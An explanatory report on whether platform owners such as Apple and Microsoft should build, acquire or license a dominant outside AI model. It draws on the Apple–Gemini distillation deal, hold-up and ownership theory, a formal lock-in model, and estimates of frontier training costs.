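# Build, Acquire or License: How Platform Owners Respond to a Dominant Outside AI Model

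## What a platform owner is choosing between

A platform owner controls a product that other firms build on or that people use to reach services. Examples are Apple with iOS, Microsoft with Windows, Amazon with its Alexa devices and Meta with WhatsApp. These companies all now want their products to include a large language model, which is software that reads a request in ordinary words and then writes, summarizes or acts in reply. The strongest model often belongs to another company, sometimes a direct competitor.

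The platform owner can build its own model, acquire a company that has one, or license a model that another company continues to own. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these options, and classifying them requires some background on what each side contributes.

### What the platform owner already has

Software that ships with a phone reaches everyone who buys the phone, and the company that writes the operating system decides which programs open by default. Users can usually change a default, but many never do, which makes the position valuable. Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in Safari, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026). Economic Liberties' *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* puts the figure at an estimated $20 billion, though the group is campaigning for courts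 to ban the payments. Defaults also affect which companies get data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google's default agreements denied rival search engines the volume of queries they needed to compete.

The platform owner also holds the user's messages, calendar and location, and it decides whether one program may act inside another. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describe this control on Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. The Commission lists eleven features that an AI assistant relies on, which determine how a user summons the assistant, what it can access about the user's situation, what it can do in other apps, and how much of the phone's hardware it can use. Google kept many of these features almost exclusively for its own assistant, Gemini.

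In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open all eleven, mostly by August 2027. Google keeps some say even so. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that five of the features now sit behind a certification scheme that Google administers. Those five include every feature that lets an assistant act in other apps or change the phone's settings. A rival may answer to its own wake word without a certificate, but it may need one to send a message on the user's behalf. (The Commission adds that independent bodies will certify apps alongside Google, and that Google may attach no commercial conditions.)

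### What a foundation model adds

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains for general use and that companies then adapt to many products. It is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training.

Apple's description of its 2026 models lists the training steps in their usual order. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights after each prediction. Apple then fine-tunes the model on worked examples of good answers. Next, reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts and shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. Finally, Apple compresses the model to fit the chips it will run on. Apple's smallest model has 3 billion weights. The largest one that runs on a device has 20 billion, of which it uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time.

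Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money for every request. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

API access lets a customer use a model without having a copy of it. The customer's software sends text to the supplier's servers, which run the model and send text back. The supplier charges by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Google's API traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in autumn 2026, up 40% in three months (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

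*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the developer, which supplies a model, from the deployer, which turns it into a product. The deployer tests how the model behaves, connects it to data and tools, and adjusts it to the task, sometimes by altering its weights and sometimes only by rewriting its instructions. A platform owner has to do this work, called adaptation, whether it builds, acquires or licenses the model.

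### Why an assistant is not like a screen

A phone maker can buy screens from a rival without much worry, because the supplier never deals with the customer and the screen shows whatever app the customer opened.

An assistant can come between users and their apps. One of the Commission's examples is a user who asks for food from a restaurant, perhaps adding only "as usual". The assistant opens a delivery app, picks the dish and fills in the address. If the user has not named an app, something has to choose one, and the user may never see the alternatives. Restaurants and delivery firms then depend on the assistant much as websites depend on a search engine. If an outside supplier owns the assistant, it takes over the platform owner's contact with the user, a loss usually called disintermediation. Search engines already face a version of this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's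 *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) called generative AI "a formidable nascent threat" to them.

All this is true of the assistant but much less true of the model underneath it. The two are easy to confuse because Google uses the name Gemini for both, as Lovejoy notes in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (2026). Apple drew on the models but not the assistant. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple runs none of Google's client code and does not use Google Search as its source of knowledge, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). A piece of Apple software called the System Orchestrator decides which model handles each request. Used this way, a model is much closer to a screen, though not fully like one, because it still interprets what the user meant.

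A platform owner can also let in outside assistants while deciding which of its tools they can be used for. Before iOS 27 came out, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that users would be able to set an outside service as the default for some of Apple's writing and image tools.

### Dominant in what sense

People call an outside model dominant when it is the most capable, has the most users, or is the one consumers know and ask for. In autumn 2026, no single company led on all three.

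Rijo reported in October that Carbon, a Google model, topped one AI index. That month ChatGPT had 55.7% of web traffic to generative AI sites, Gemini 24.2% and Anthropic's Claude 11.5%, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb in 林's *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026). So Google led that index while Gemini drew less than half as much traffic as ChatGPT. One index is weak evidence of capability, because different tests rank the models differently and the lead changes often.

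Use of AI assistants is hard to measure. OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, in an interview that IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) summarized in November. Google reports a billion monthly users for the Gemini app, which includes anyone who opened it once. Similarweb leaves out phone apps, where Gemini gets much of its use through Android. By the research firm Sensor Tower's count, ChatGPT's share among assistant apps had fallen to 46.4% at the end of May. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, treated the drop as a milestone.

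These numbers are also an imperfect measure of model quality. Google builds Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software, so people come across it without looking for it, and some of its use reflects Google's distribution. None of the figures measures brand directly, but someone who types in ChatGPT's address has at least chosen it by name.

Which sense of "dominant" matters depends on what the platform owner plans to do. Brand matters if users will see the supplier's name, as they do with ChatGPT on the iPhone, but matters little if the model works unseen behind Siri. Heavy use shows that the supplier can reach consumers without the platform owner's help. Capability matters most for the choice between building, acquiring and licensing. Here, "a dominant outside model" without further qualification means one that is clearly better than anything the platform owner could field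 itself on the tasks its product needs. A high rank on a general index is only a rough guide to that.

### Build, acquire, license, and what lies between

Building means the platform owner trains its own model, holds the weights, and can retrain or ship the model without anyone's consent. Acquiring means it buys the developer, or enough of the developer's people and rights to effectively get the model too. Licensing means it pays to use a model that someone else still owns, within the contract's limits on time, place and purpose.

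A platform owner can have control over the weights, over changes or over ending the arrangement without having all three. The table is ordered roughly from least control to most, and its entries describe the usual case, which a particular contract can change.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can change the model | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Supplier | Supplier; the platform owner adjusts instructions and sometimes fine-tunes through the supplier's tools | Either side, under the contract; the supplier can also retire a version |
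| Supplier's model on the platform owner's servers | Supplier owns them; the platform owner runs a copy | Supplier, plus any fine-tuning the contract allows | Supplier, when the term runs out |
| Custom model | Whichever side the contract names | Supplier, to the platform owner's specification | Either side, under the contract |
| Right to distill | Supplier keeps the large model; the platform owner holds the smaller one | Platform owner, for the smaller one | Supplier can cut off new outputs, but the smaller model normally stays |
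| Minority stake | Supplier | Supplier, perhaps under some influence from the investor | The stake lasts until sold; access to the model needs its own contract |
| License-and-hire deal | Startup, and the platform owner under license | Platform owner, with the staff it hired | Depends on the license; the staff can leave |
| Full purchase | Platform owner | Platform owner | Platform owner |
| Training from scratch | Platform owner | Platform owner | Platform owner |

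Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The large model produces answers and reasoning for a batch of tasks, and the developer trains a smaller model on both. The smaller model learns to answer similarly with far less computing power, and may be small enough to run offline on a phone. According to The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access*, Apple is paying for what Chinese AI companies allegedly do in secret. The technique is the same in both cases, so a "right to distill" is largely permission to use it, plus better access to the large model.

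The minority stake doesn't fit the order well. An investor may own a tenth of a developer and still use its model through the same API as everyone else. The stake buys a share of the profits and perhaps some influence over the company. A platform owner that wants control of the model itself would often do better with the right to distill it.

In a license-and-hire deal, a platform owner pays a startup for its technology and hires its leading staff, while the startup remains a separate company. A full purchase leaves no separate company. Xu and colleagues cite the data firm Databricks' purchase of the model developer MosaicML as an example. Even a platform owner that trains a model from scratch depends partly on others, because few make everything a training run needs. Apple did its latest pre-training on cloud TPUs, chips that Google designs.

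The table has no separate row for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so a platform owner can keep and modify a copy, subject to the license, without acquiring the developer. Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 150,000 published derivatives by August 2026, according to a count by the model-sharing site Hugging Face cited by Xu and colleagues. A developer cannot practically take back copies that people have downloaded, but it can stop publishing the weights of new models. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, then released Muse Spark in 2026 without publishing its weights.

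### A hard case: a model refined on a rival's outputs

One contract can combine several of these rows. Lessin, Efrati and Woo of The Information (2026) reported in *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google's Big Gemini Model* that Apple may fine-tune Gemini, has complete access to it in Apple's own data centers, and may make smaller models from it. People disagree about what to call the product Apple then shipped, which makes it a good test of the definitions.

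In January 2026, Google and Apple said in a joint statement that the next Apple models would be "based on" Gemini (Google, 2026). In June, Apple described the five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, told reporters that Apple had trained four of them on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", a technique called distillation. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, nevertheless described the new Siri as running on a custom Gemini model. The contract might show which description is accurate, but the two companies disclosed no financial or technical details when they announced the deal, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

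Part of the disagreement arises because Apple has not said where its models' foundation came from. Apple writes that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialized. If that foundation was Gemini weights, Apple has customized a licensed model. If it came from Apple's own pre-training run, Apple built the models and paid to use Gemini for some of their training. Apple mentions the foundation right after describing how it scaled up its pre-training, which favors the second reading, but the phrase "based on" favors the first.

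On the second reading, the answers to the three questions in the table are mixed. Apple holds the weights of the four distilled models and can retrain them when it likes, but it cannot repeat the refining step without Google or another supplier as good and as willing. The existing models therefore count as built, and the method of improving them as licensed. Calling the whole arrangement "built" would leave out Apple's dependence on a supplier, while calling it "licensed" would wrongly imply that Google could switch Siri off.

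How much Google could switch off depends on terms the companies have not published. The models on phones already sold would presumably keep working, since the weights are on the phones. The fifth model, which handles the most demanding requests, is more exposed because it runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple says the setup prevents anyone there from reading user data, but Google still owns the data center.

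## The economic theory of making an input or buying it

A platform owner that licenses a model is buying an input, much as a publisher buys printing. Economists have long studied when a firm should buy an input and when it should control production, either by building its own or by acquiring the supplier. They call it vertical integration when one company owns both the input and the product that uses it.

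Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when markets can coordinate production through prices. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. One long contract saves on negotiation, but the further ahead the buyer looks, the less it knows what it will want the supplier to do. So the contract sets limits on the supplier's duties and leaves the details for later. When the buyer gets to decide those details, the arrangement starts to look like a firm. Coase thought this mattered more for services, especially labor, than for goods, because a contract for goods can state the main points in advance.

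This explains why long contracts are vague, and later economists explained why that vagueness can be expensive. A buyer makes investments that would be worth less with any other supplier, but the contract can't cover every future event. When something unforeseen happens, the supplier can demand better terms, because the buyer would lose part of its investment by leaving. A buyer that expects this may prefer to own the supplier.

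### The hold-up argument

Economists call such a demand "hold-up" and the investment that makes it possible "specific." Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), defines specific assets as those that lose value when moved to another use or user. Examples include a factory next door to its only customer and employees' knowledge of one customer's equipment. Employees often gain such knowledge on the job, after the contract starts. A buyer that chose among many bidders at the outset may then find only one worth dealing with at renewal.

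Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give a numerical example of the problem. The owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Of this, $4,000 pays for the press and $1,500 for running it, so the owner breaks even. Another publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its offer to just above $3,500, and the owner still does best by accepting. The $2,000 difference is what the publisher can take without losing the use of the press. If there were no second publisher, the first could push the price down to about $2,500, because the owner could earn only $1,000 a day, after running costs, by moving the press elsewhere.

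The supplier can also squeeze the customer. A newspaper can't find another press overnight, so the press owner can report breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more money. Suing doesn't help much, since the newspaper loses sales during the case. Klein and colleagues observed that newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally didn't, because books are less urgent and can be printed on any press in the country. An assistant on a phone is much closer to the newspaper, because users expect a reply within seconds and the platform owner has already paid to fit its product to one model.

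If only one company sells a good enough model, it can charge a high price on the first day, before the customer has invested anything. This is ordinary monopoly power rather than hold-up, and Klein and colleagues separate the two because either can occur without the other. The distinction matters for acquisitions because a platform owner that buys a monopolist will usually have to pay for the expected monopoly profits in the purchase price, so the acquisition saves it less than it might hope.

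### The disputed case of Fisher Body

For decades, the standard example of hold-up was General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 the two signed a ten-year contract under which General Motors would buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6%. This commitment gave Fisher the confidence to invest in specialized machines. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors came to think the price was far too high, Fisher refused to build plants next to General Motors' own, and General Motors completed a merger with Fisher in 1926 to end these disputes.

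Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, rejected nearly all of this. General Motors already owned 60% of Fisher before 1926, the body plants were not far from its factories, and he found no evidence of a hold-up. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, described the relationship before the merger as one of trust. In reply, Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepted that Fisher had put all its new plants of 1922 to 1924 beside General Motors' factories. He argued that Fisher had only threatened to refuse, and that the hold-up itself happened in negotiation. That is possible but hard to check, because a successful threat would leave no badly placed factory as evidence.

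The evidence for the theory extends beyond one car company. Williamson, who was one of its founders and so not a neutral judge, counted more than 800 empirical tests of it by 2006 and cited a review that found them broadly supportive.

*The holdup game* (2020) recounts that in 1934, eight years after the merger, the Fisher brothers threatened to leave General Motors together, which William du Pont called "almost a hold up". General Motors owned all of Fisher Body's shares but still depended on the brothers. Klein and colleagues had argued in 1978 that buying a company doesn't buy what its employees know, even when its value lies in that knowledge. A platform owner that acquires a model developer gets the weights, but the researchers can resign.

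### What ownership changes

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, found a gap in the hold-up argument. Earlier writers had explained why an outside supplier might behave badly, but not why the same self-interested people would behave better as employees. Ownership also doesn't make it easier to write a complete contract.

Grossman and Hart's answer concerns decisions that the contract doesn't cover. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies and the book sells unexpectedly well. If the contract has no clause on a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart call this power a residual right of control, and define ownership as holding all such rights over an asset. In their model the two sides can still bargain, so the second run happens whenever it is worthwhile. But a printer who owns the press can refuse,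 and so gets a larger share of the profit than if the publisher owned it.

Each side can predict that split when it decides how much effort to make at the start. A publisher that expects to lose half the gains from a second run will spend less promoting the book. If the publisher buys the press, it has more reason to invest but the printer has less, and any choice of owner weakens someone's incentives in this way. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another when control raises the productivity of the buyer's managers by more than losing control lowers the productivity of the other firm's managers.

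Williamson found a similar limit by asking why one giant firm doesn't do everything. Such a firm could promise to interfere in the businesses it buys only when that helps, but nobody could rely on the promise, because the firm also keeps the accounts and can shift profits to itself.

The question of who may keep an old version of a model running is very similar to that of the second print run. Under API access the supplier holds the weights, so if the contract has no clause on retirement, the supplier decides when a version ends. The platform owner then has to rework the prompts and tests it built around that version. If it had its own copy of the weights, it could keep the old version running for as long as it liked. But if a model is good mainly because of its developer's researchers, a platform owner that takes control away from them may damage what it paid for.

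### How specific adaptation work is

Some adaptation work is entirely tied to one provider. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for models whose developers keep the weights private. The deployer cleans its data and uploads it. The provider fine-tunes the model on that data and hosts the result, charging once for the tuning and again for each use. The tuned weights never leave the provider's servers, so a deployer that changes providers loses them.

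The cleaned data, however, can train another model. For the legal assistant CoCounsel, lawyers, subject experts and engineers spent six months refining a set of about 30,000 legal questions. Most of that work would still be useful with another supplier's model, and it was probably harder to do than the tuning run.

The tests a deployer uses to judge answers, the connections between the model and other software, and the staff's sense of where a model tends to fail all fall between the data and the tuned weights in how well they carry over to another model. How well depends on the product. Xu and colleagues contrast a code assistant whose tests and integrations are closely fitted to one model family, and so would be costly to move, with a standardized workflow designed to run on any model.

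A platform owner has some choice over how specific its product is to one model. Williamson notes that a buyer can redesign a product to make it less specific, though the product then performs somewhat worse. Software that can route a request to any of several models, as Apple's System Orchestrator does among Apple's own, makes each model easier to replace, but the product loses whatever it would have gained from exploiting one model's peculiarities.

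Xu and colleagues also suggest a way to measure specificity. A company would give its teams different amounts of experience with one supplier's model, then have them adapt both that model and a rival's to the same standard on new tasks. If experience lowers the cost of adapting only the familiar model, the experience is specific to that model. If it lowers the cost for both, most of the lock-in disappears.

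### What a contract can fix

A contract can set the price per token, the length of the deal, how often the service must be available, what happens to user data and whether the customer may hold a copy of the weights. It is much harder to specify the quality of a model that doesn't exist yet, or what the platform owner's product will need in three years. A customer who buys tokens is buying a service that changes with each model version rather than a fixed commodity, and Coase expected contracts to work least well for services of this kind.

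Price clauses can also fail. If Klein's account of Fisher Body is right, a formula that both sides accepted in 1919 had become intolerable to one of them by 1924 because output per machine had grown so much. A platform owner that fixes a price per token for several years is making a similar bet about how much people will use its assistant and what computing will cost.

Reputation can deter some cheating that a contract can't prevent. Klein and colleagues reason that a supplier won't cheat if the future profit it expects from a customer exceeds what it could gain by cheating once. A customer may pay somewhat above cost so that the supplier has something to lose. This protection gets more expensive as the possible gain from cheating grows, and it weakens when both sides know the relationship is about to end, unless the supplier cares about its reputation with other customers. A company that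 sells API access to many customers has good reason to care. But if the supplier also competes with the platform owner, it may profit when the platform's product gets worse, which makes cheating more tempting.

### How many suppliers there are

Qian and colleagues describe the market as a small number of model providers serving many deployers. The number of usable models depends on the quality the product needs. Xu and colleagues cite a July 2026 benchmark report that placed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, third on its index and comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A platform owner could keep its own copy of such a model, though its tests and know-how might still tie it to that model family.

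The number of suppliers matters both when the platform owner first signs and when it renews. At signing, the number of good candidates affects the opening price. At renewal, only the suppliers it could switch to without redoing too much work count, and there are usually fewer of them. If one outside model is clearly ahead on the tasks the product needs, there may be only one candidate at both dates.

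The hold-up argument is therefore strong for a platform owner that tunes one private model on the supplier's servers and couldn't sell its product with anything weaker, but weak for one that keeps its data and tests portable and could accept the second-best model. A company that protects itself by maintaining a standby falls between the two. Klein and colleagues count the standby as a real cost of possible hold-up, since the customer pays for spare capacity even if the supplier never exploits its position.

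### Who gets the profit, and who can use what they buy

Another argument favors licensing. In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) tried to explain why innovators often earn little from their inventions while customers and imitators do well. He argued that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to turn the invention into sales. The ease of imitation depends on the nature of the technology and on legal protection, which *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* together calls the "regime of appropriability".

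A platform owner's default placement and user data are complementary assets, and distillation and open weights make models easier to imitate. On this view, a platform owner can let several developers compete to supply it and keep much of the profit without owning a model. Google's payments to Apple to be Safari's default search engine fit this pattern, because the owner of the better-known technology pays the owner of the distribution.

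The argument holds only if the platform's assets are scarcer than the model. Qian and colleagues analyze the opposite case, in which one provider supplies a model to two deployers that sell competing products built on it. They find that policies that intensify quality competition between the deployers raise the provider's profit and reduce the deployers' profits. Google and OpenAI also already reach users directly, so neither depends on Apple the way a small inventor might.

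Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, give a reason for firms to do some research even when they buy technology. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially, and argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Research therefore produces both new results and staff who can understand other people's results. They tested the theory by comparing research spending as a share of sales with survey measures of technological opportunity in different fields. The results broadly fitted the theory, including its surprising implication that knowledge leaking out of other firms can encourage a firm to do more research of its own, because it has more to absorb.

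Apple's right to distill Gemini, meaning to train a smaller model on its outputs, would be worth little without people who can choose the tasks, run the training and tell whether the smaller model has improved. Even a company that only uses a model through an API needs someone who can judge competing models. These needs are a reason to keep a capable research team, but they don't show that the team should train a frontier model. Cohen and Levinthal's evidence, which is decades older than language models, can't settle how large the team should be.

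### A model of staying or switching

Xu and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a mathematical model with two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer is the only supplier, and a deployer builds a product on the incumbent's model. In the second, an entrant offers an equally capable model, and the deployer chooses between the two. A platform owner that licenses a model is in the deployer's position.

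The incumbent starts by choosing a fee, w₁, which can be high or low, and a level of openness, η₁ (eta), which covers everything it releases that makes its model easier to adapt, from documentation to weights. The deployer then chooses how much to adapt the model. This determines the quality of its product, Q₁, and people use the product in proportion to its quality, so Q₁ also measures usage. The deployer earns θ (theta) per unit of use and pays the fee out of that. Its adaptation costs are:

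- First period: cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)
- Second period, if it stays: cQ₂² / ((1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂))
- Second period, if it switches: cQ₂² / ((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂))

Here c sets the general level of costs, and η₂ is the openness of whichever model the deployer uses in the second period. Because quality is squared, doubling it quadruples the cost. The parameter k measures how much the deployer learns from using the incumbent's model, and it appears only in the cost of staying. The incumbent's earlier openness, η₁, appears in the cost of switching because published tools and technical details also help with a rival's model.

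In the second period both developers charge the low fee and are as open as possible, so those terms cancel. Staying is then at least as cheap as switching when 1 + kQ₁ is at least 1 + η₁, or

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The deployer stays with the incumbent if what it has learned about the incumbent's model is worth at least as much as the benefit the rival has gained from the incumbent's disclosures. The amount of adaptation that maximizes the deployer's first-period profit is Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c, so a lower fee w₁ leads to more use and more learning, which makes the deployer easier to keep.

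The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the deployer leave in the second period. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to retain the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, builds up usage and can be more open without losing the deployer. The table uses Xu and colleagues' example, in which θ = 5, c = 1, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can't exceed 1.5.

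| Strategy | When the incumbent chooses it | First-period fee | First-period openness | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | k up to 0.192 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Entrant |
| Defend | k from 0.192 to 0.237 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Incumbent |
| Dominate | k from 0.237 to 0.267 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising to 1.5 | Incumbent |

Openness falls sharply as soon as the customer becomes worth keeping, and recovers once learning is strong enough to keep the customer anyway. A cheap, well-documented model may therefore come from a supplier that expects to lock its customers in, or from one that wants to sell more. Xu and colleagues warn that differences in capability or marketing can produce the same pattern.

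### What a merger does in the example

If the incumbent and the deployer merge, the merged company pays no internal fee, so it adapts the model more. But it must use its own model in both periods.

At k = 0.1, separate firms end up with Harvest. First-period quality is 2.5 × 2.5 / 2 = 3.125, and the incumbent collects 2.5 × 3.125 = 7.81 in fees. The deployer makes 3.91 in the first period and 31.64 in the second, when it uses the entrant's model. The incumbent and the deployer's joint profit is 43.36. The merged company makes 15.63 in the first period and 25.39 in the second, or 41.02 in total. Consumer surplus, the value people get from using the product, is half of quality squared in each period.

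| | Separate firms (k = 0.1 or 0.19) | Merged, k = 0.1 | Merged, k = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period quality | 3.13 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Second-period quality | 14.06 | 10.16 | 13.67 |
| Joint profit | 43.36 | 41.02 | 49.80 |
| Consumer surplus | 103.76 | 71.11 | 112.99 |

Results for the separate firms are the same at both values of k because the deployer leaves and takes no useful experience with it. For the merged company, first-period experience cuts the second-period cost of reaching a given quality by 38% when k is 0.1, which isn't enough to make up for losing access to the entrant. When k is 0.19, the cut is 54%, and both the company and its users are better off. The merger becomes profitable for the two firms at a k of about 0.124, but it leaves users worse off until k reaches about 0.172.

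The loss at k = 0.1 comes entirely from the rule that the merged company must use its own model. Without that rule, the company could make 15.63 in the first period, then switch to the entrant and make 31.64 in the second. The total, 47.27, is more than the total from either staying separate or merging under the rule. Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an extension where the merged company may use the rival for part of its business, which it does whenever the rival offers a better return.

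The two firms could get the same 47.27 without merging if the deployer paid the incumbent a flat sum in the first period and no fee per use. Any sum between 7.81 and 11.72 would leave both better off than under Harvest. Klein and colleagues argued in 1978 that when two firms each add a markup, a better contract can remove the distortion, so the markup is a poor reason for a merger. A contract can't easily remove the risk of hold-up, but hold-up can't happen in this example because Xu and colleagues study only values of k too low for the incumbent to keep the deployer at the high fee in the second period.

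### What the model leaves out

Xu and colleagues assume that the two models are equally capable. This seriously limits how well their argument applies to a platform owner facing a dominant outside model, since a large gap in capability could easily outweigh anything the deployer has learned or the supplier has disclosed. They also choose k to illustrate the argument rather than estimate it from data. If part of the deployer's experience carries over to a rival's model, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the customer.

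The deployer in the model considers only the current period when it decides how much to adapt. A real platform owner would probably think about lock-in before signing, and might limit work specific to that supplier or ask for the right to keep the weights. The model also has only two possible fees, one entrant and two periods.

Finally, the calculation compares licensing a model with sharing an owner with its developer. Common ownership resembles acquiring more than building, but the calculation does not account for researchers quitting or the merged company managing its new business badly. It also omits building, since it assumes the merged company starts with a finished model as good as anyone's and leaves out the cost of training one.

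## Building a model in-house

A platform owner that trains its own model pays for most of the work before it knows how good the result will be. It needs computing power, researchers, training data and a system for answering requests, and it needs most of these again whenever it replaces the model.

Microsoft's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, announced in June 2026, shows how much data building a model in-house can take. Microsoft pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. To gather text, the company crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion. Its researchers then trained three specialist versions, one for science and math, one for coding and one mainly for helpfulness and safety, and distilled them into a single model. The later stages of training used more than 5 million science and math questions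 and more than 160,000 coding questions.

Answering requests cheaply is a separate engineering problem. Apple (2025) shrank a model with about 3 billion weights to run on its devices. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, the model would take up about 6 gigabytes. Apple cut this to 2 bits per weight, or about 0.75 gigabytes, and then trained small add-on modules to recover lost quality. The compressed model still scored about 4.6% lower on a multilingual math test, though it did slightly better on a general-knowledge test. Bigger models need data centers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a research group's collection of estimates, puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion.

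The finished model then starts to go out of date. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If a company matched the frontier in January and then stopped training, its rivals could download something as good by about May.

### What a frontier model costs

Published cost estimates often cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database. The record cost is now in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the record when GPT-4 came out in 2023.

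Companies rarely disclose these costs, so researchers estimate them from the amount of computing involved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimate of training cost assumes an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, costing $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. It also assumes that pre-training runs achieve 15% to 35% of that speed in practice, a fraction called utilization. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost $22 million. The same run would cost $12 million with the most favorable values and $56 million with the least favorable, so an estimate like this can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

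The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that it accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released.

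Salaries come on top of this. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, according to accounts first published in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Denain and Wu estimate that about $5 billion of that went to computing, including about $0.5 billion for final runs. If the accounts and the estimates count the same things, staff and everything else took about $2.8 billion. A budget for the final runs alone would have covered about a sixteenth of research and development spending. That spending reached $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, according to TechSpot. The Financial Times reported that people familiar with the matter had confirmed the audited figures, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

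Epoch AI broke down spending at three other developers. The Anthropic figures are based on press reports of the company's late-2025 projections, and the MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from those companies' listing documents.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
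| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Anthropic's costs have since grown several times over. It reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense on revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The research firm Sacra puts the third-quarter expense at $9.863 billion. In all of 2023, the company spent $433 million (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, 2026). These totals cover both research and serving customers, so they are only an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on research computing.

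A latecomer might need to spend much less. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can see which ideas worked for the leaders, skip many of the experiments and put a larger share of its money into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, each less than a twentieth of OpenAI's $5 billion.

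A large American platform owner probably couldn't match those budgets by copying the method. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to distill them. If so, Anthropic's research budget paid for some of MiniMax's progress, whereas Apple has to pay Google for similar access.

### A model for one feature

A platform owner that wants to transcribe meetings doesn't need a frontier model. Ten people built Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*. In Microsoft's tests, it made fewer errors than OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 in all 25 languages compared.

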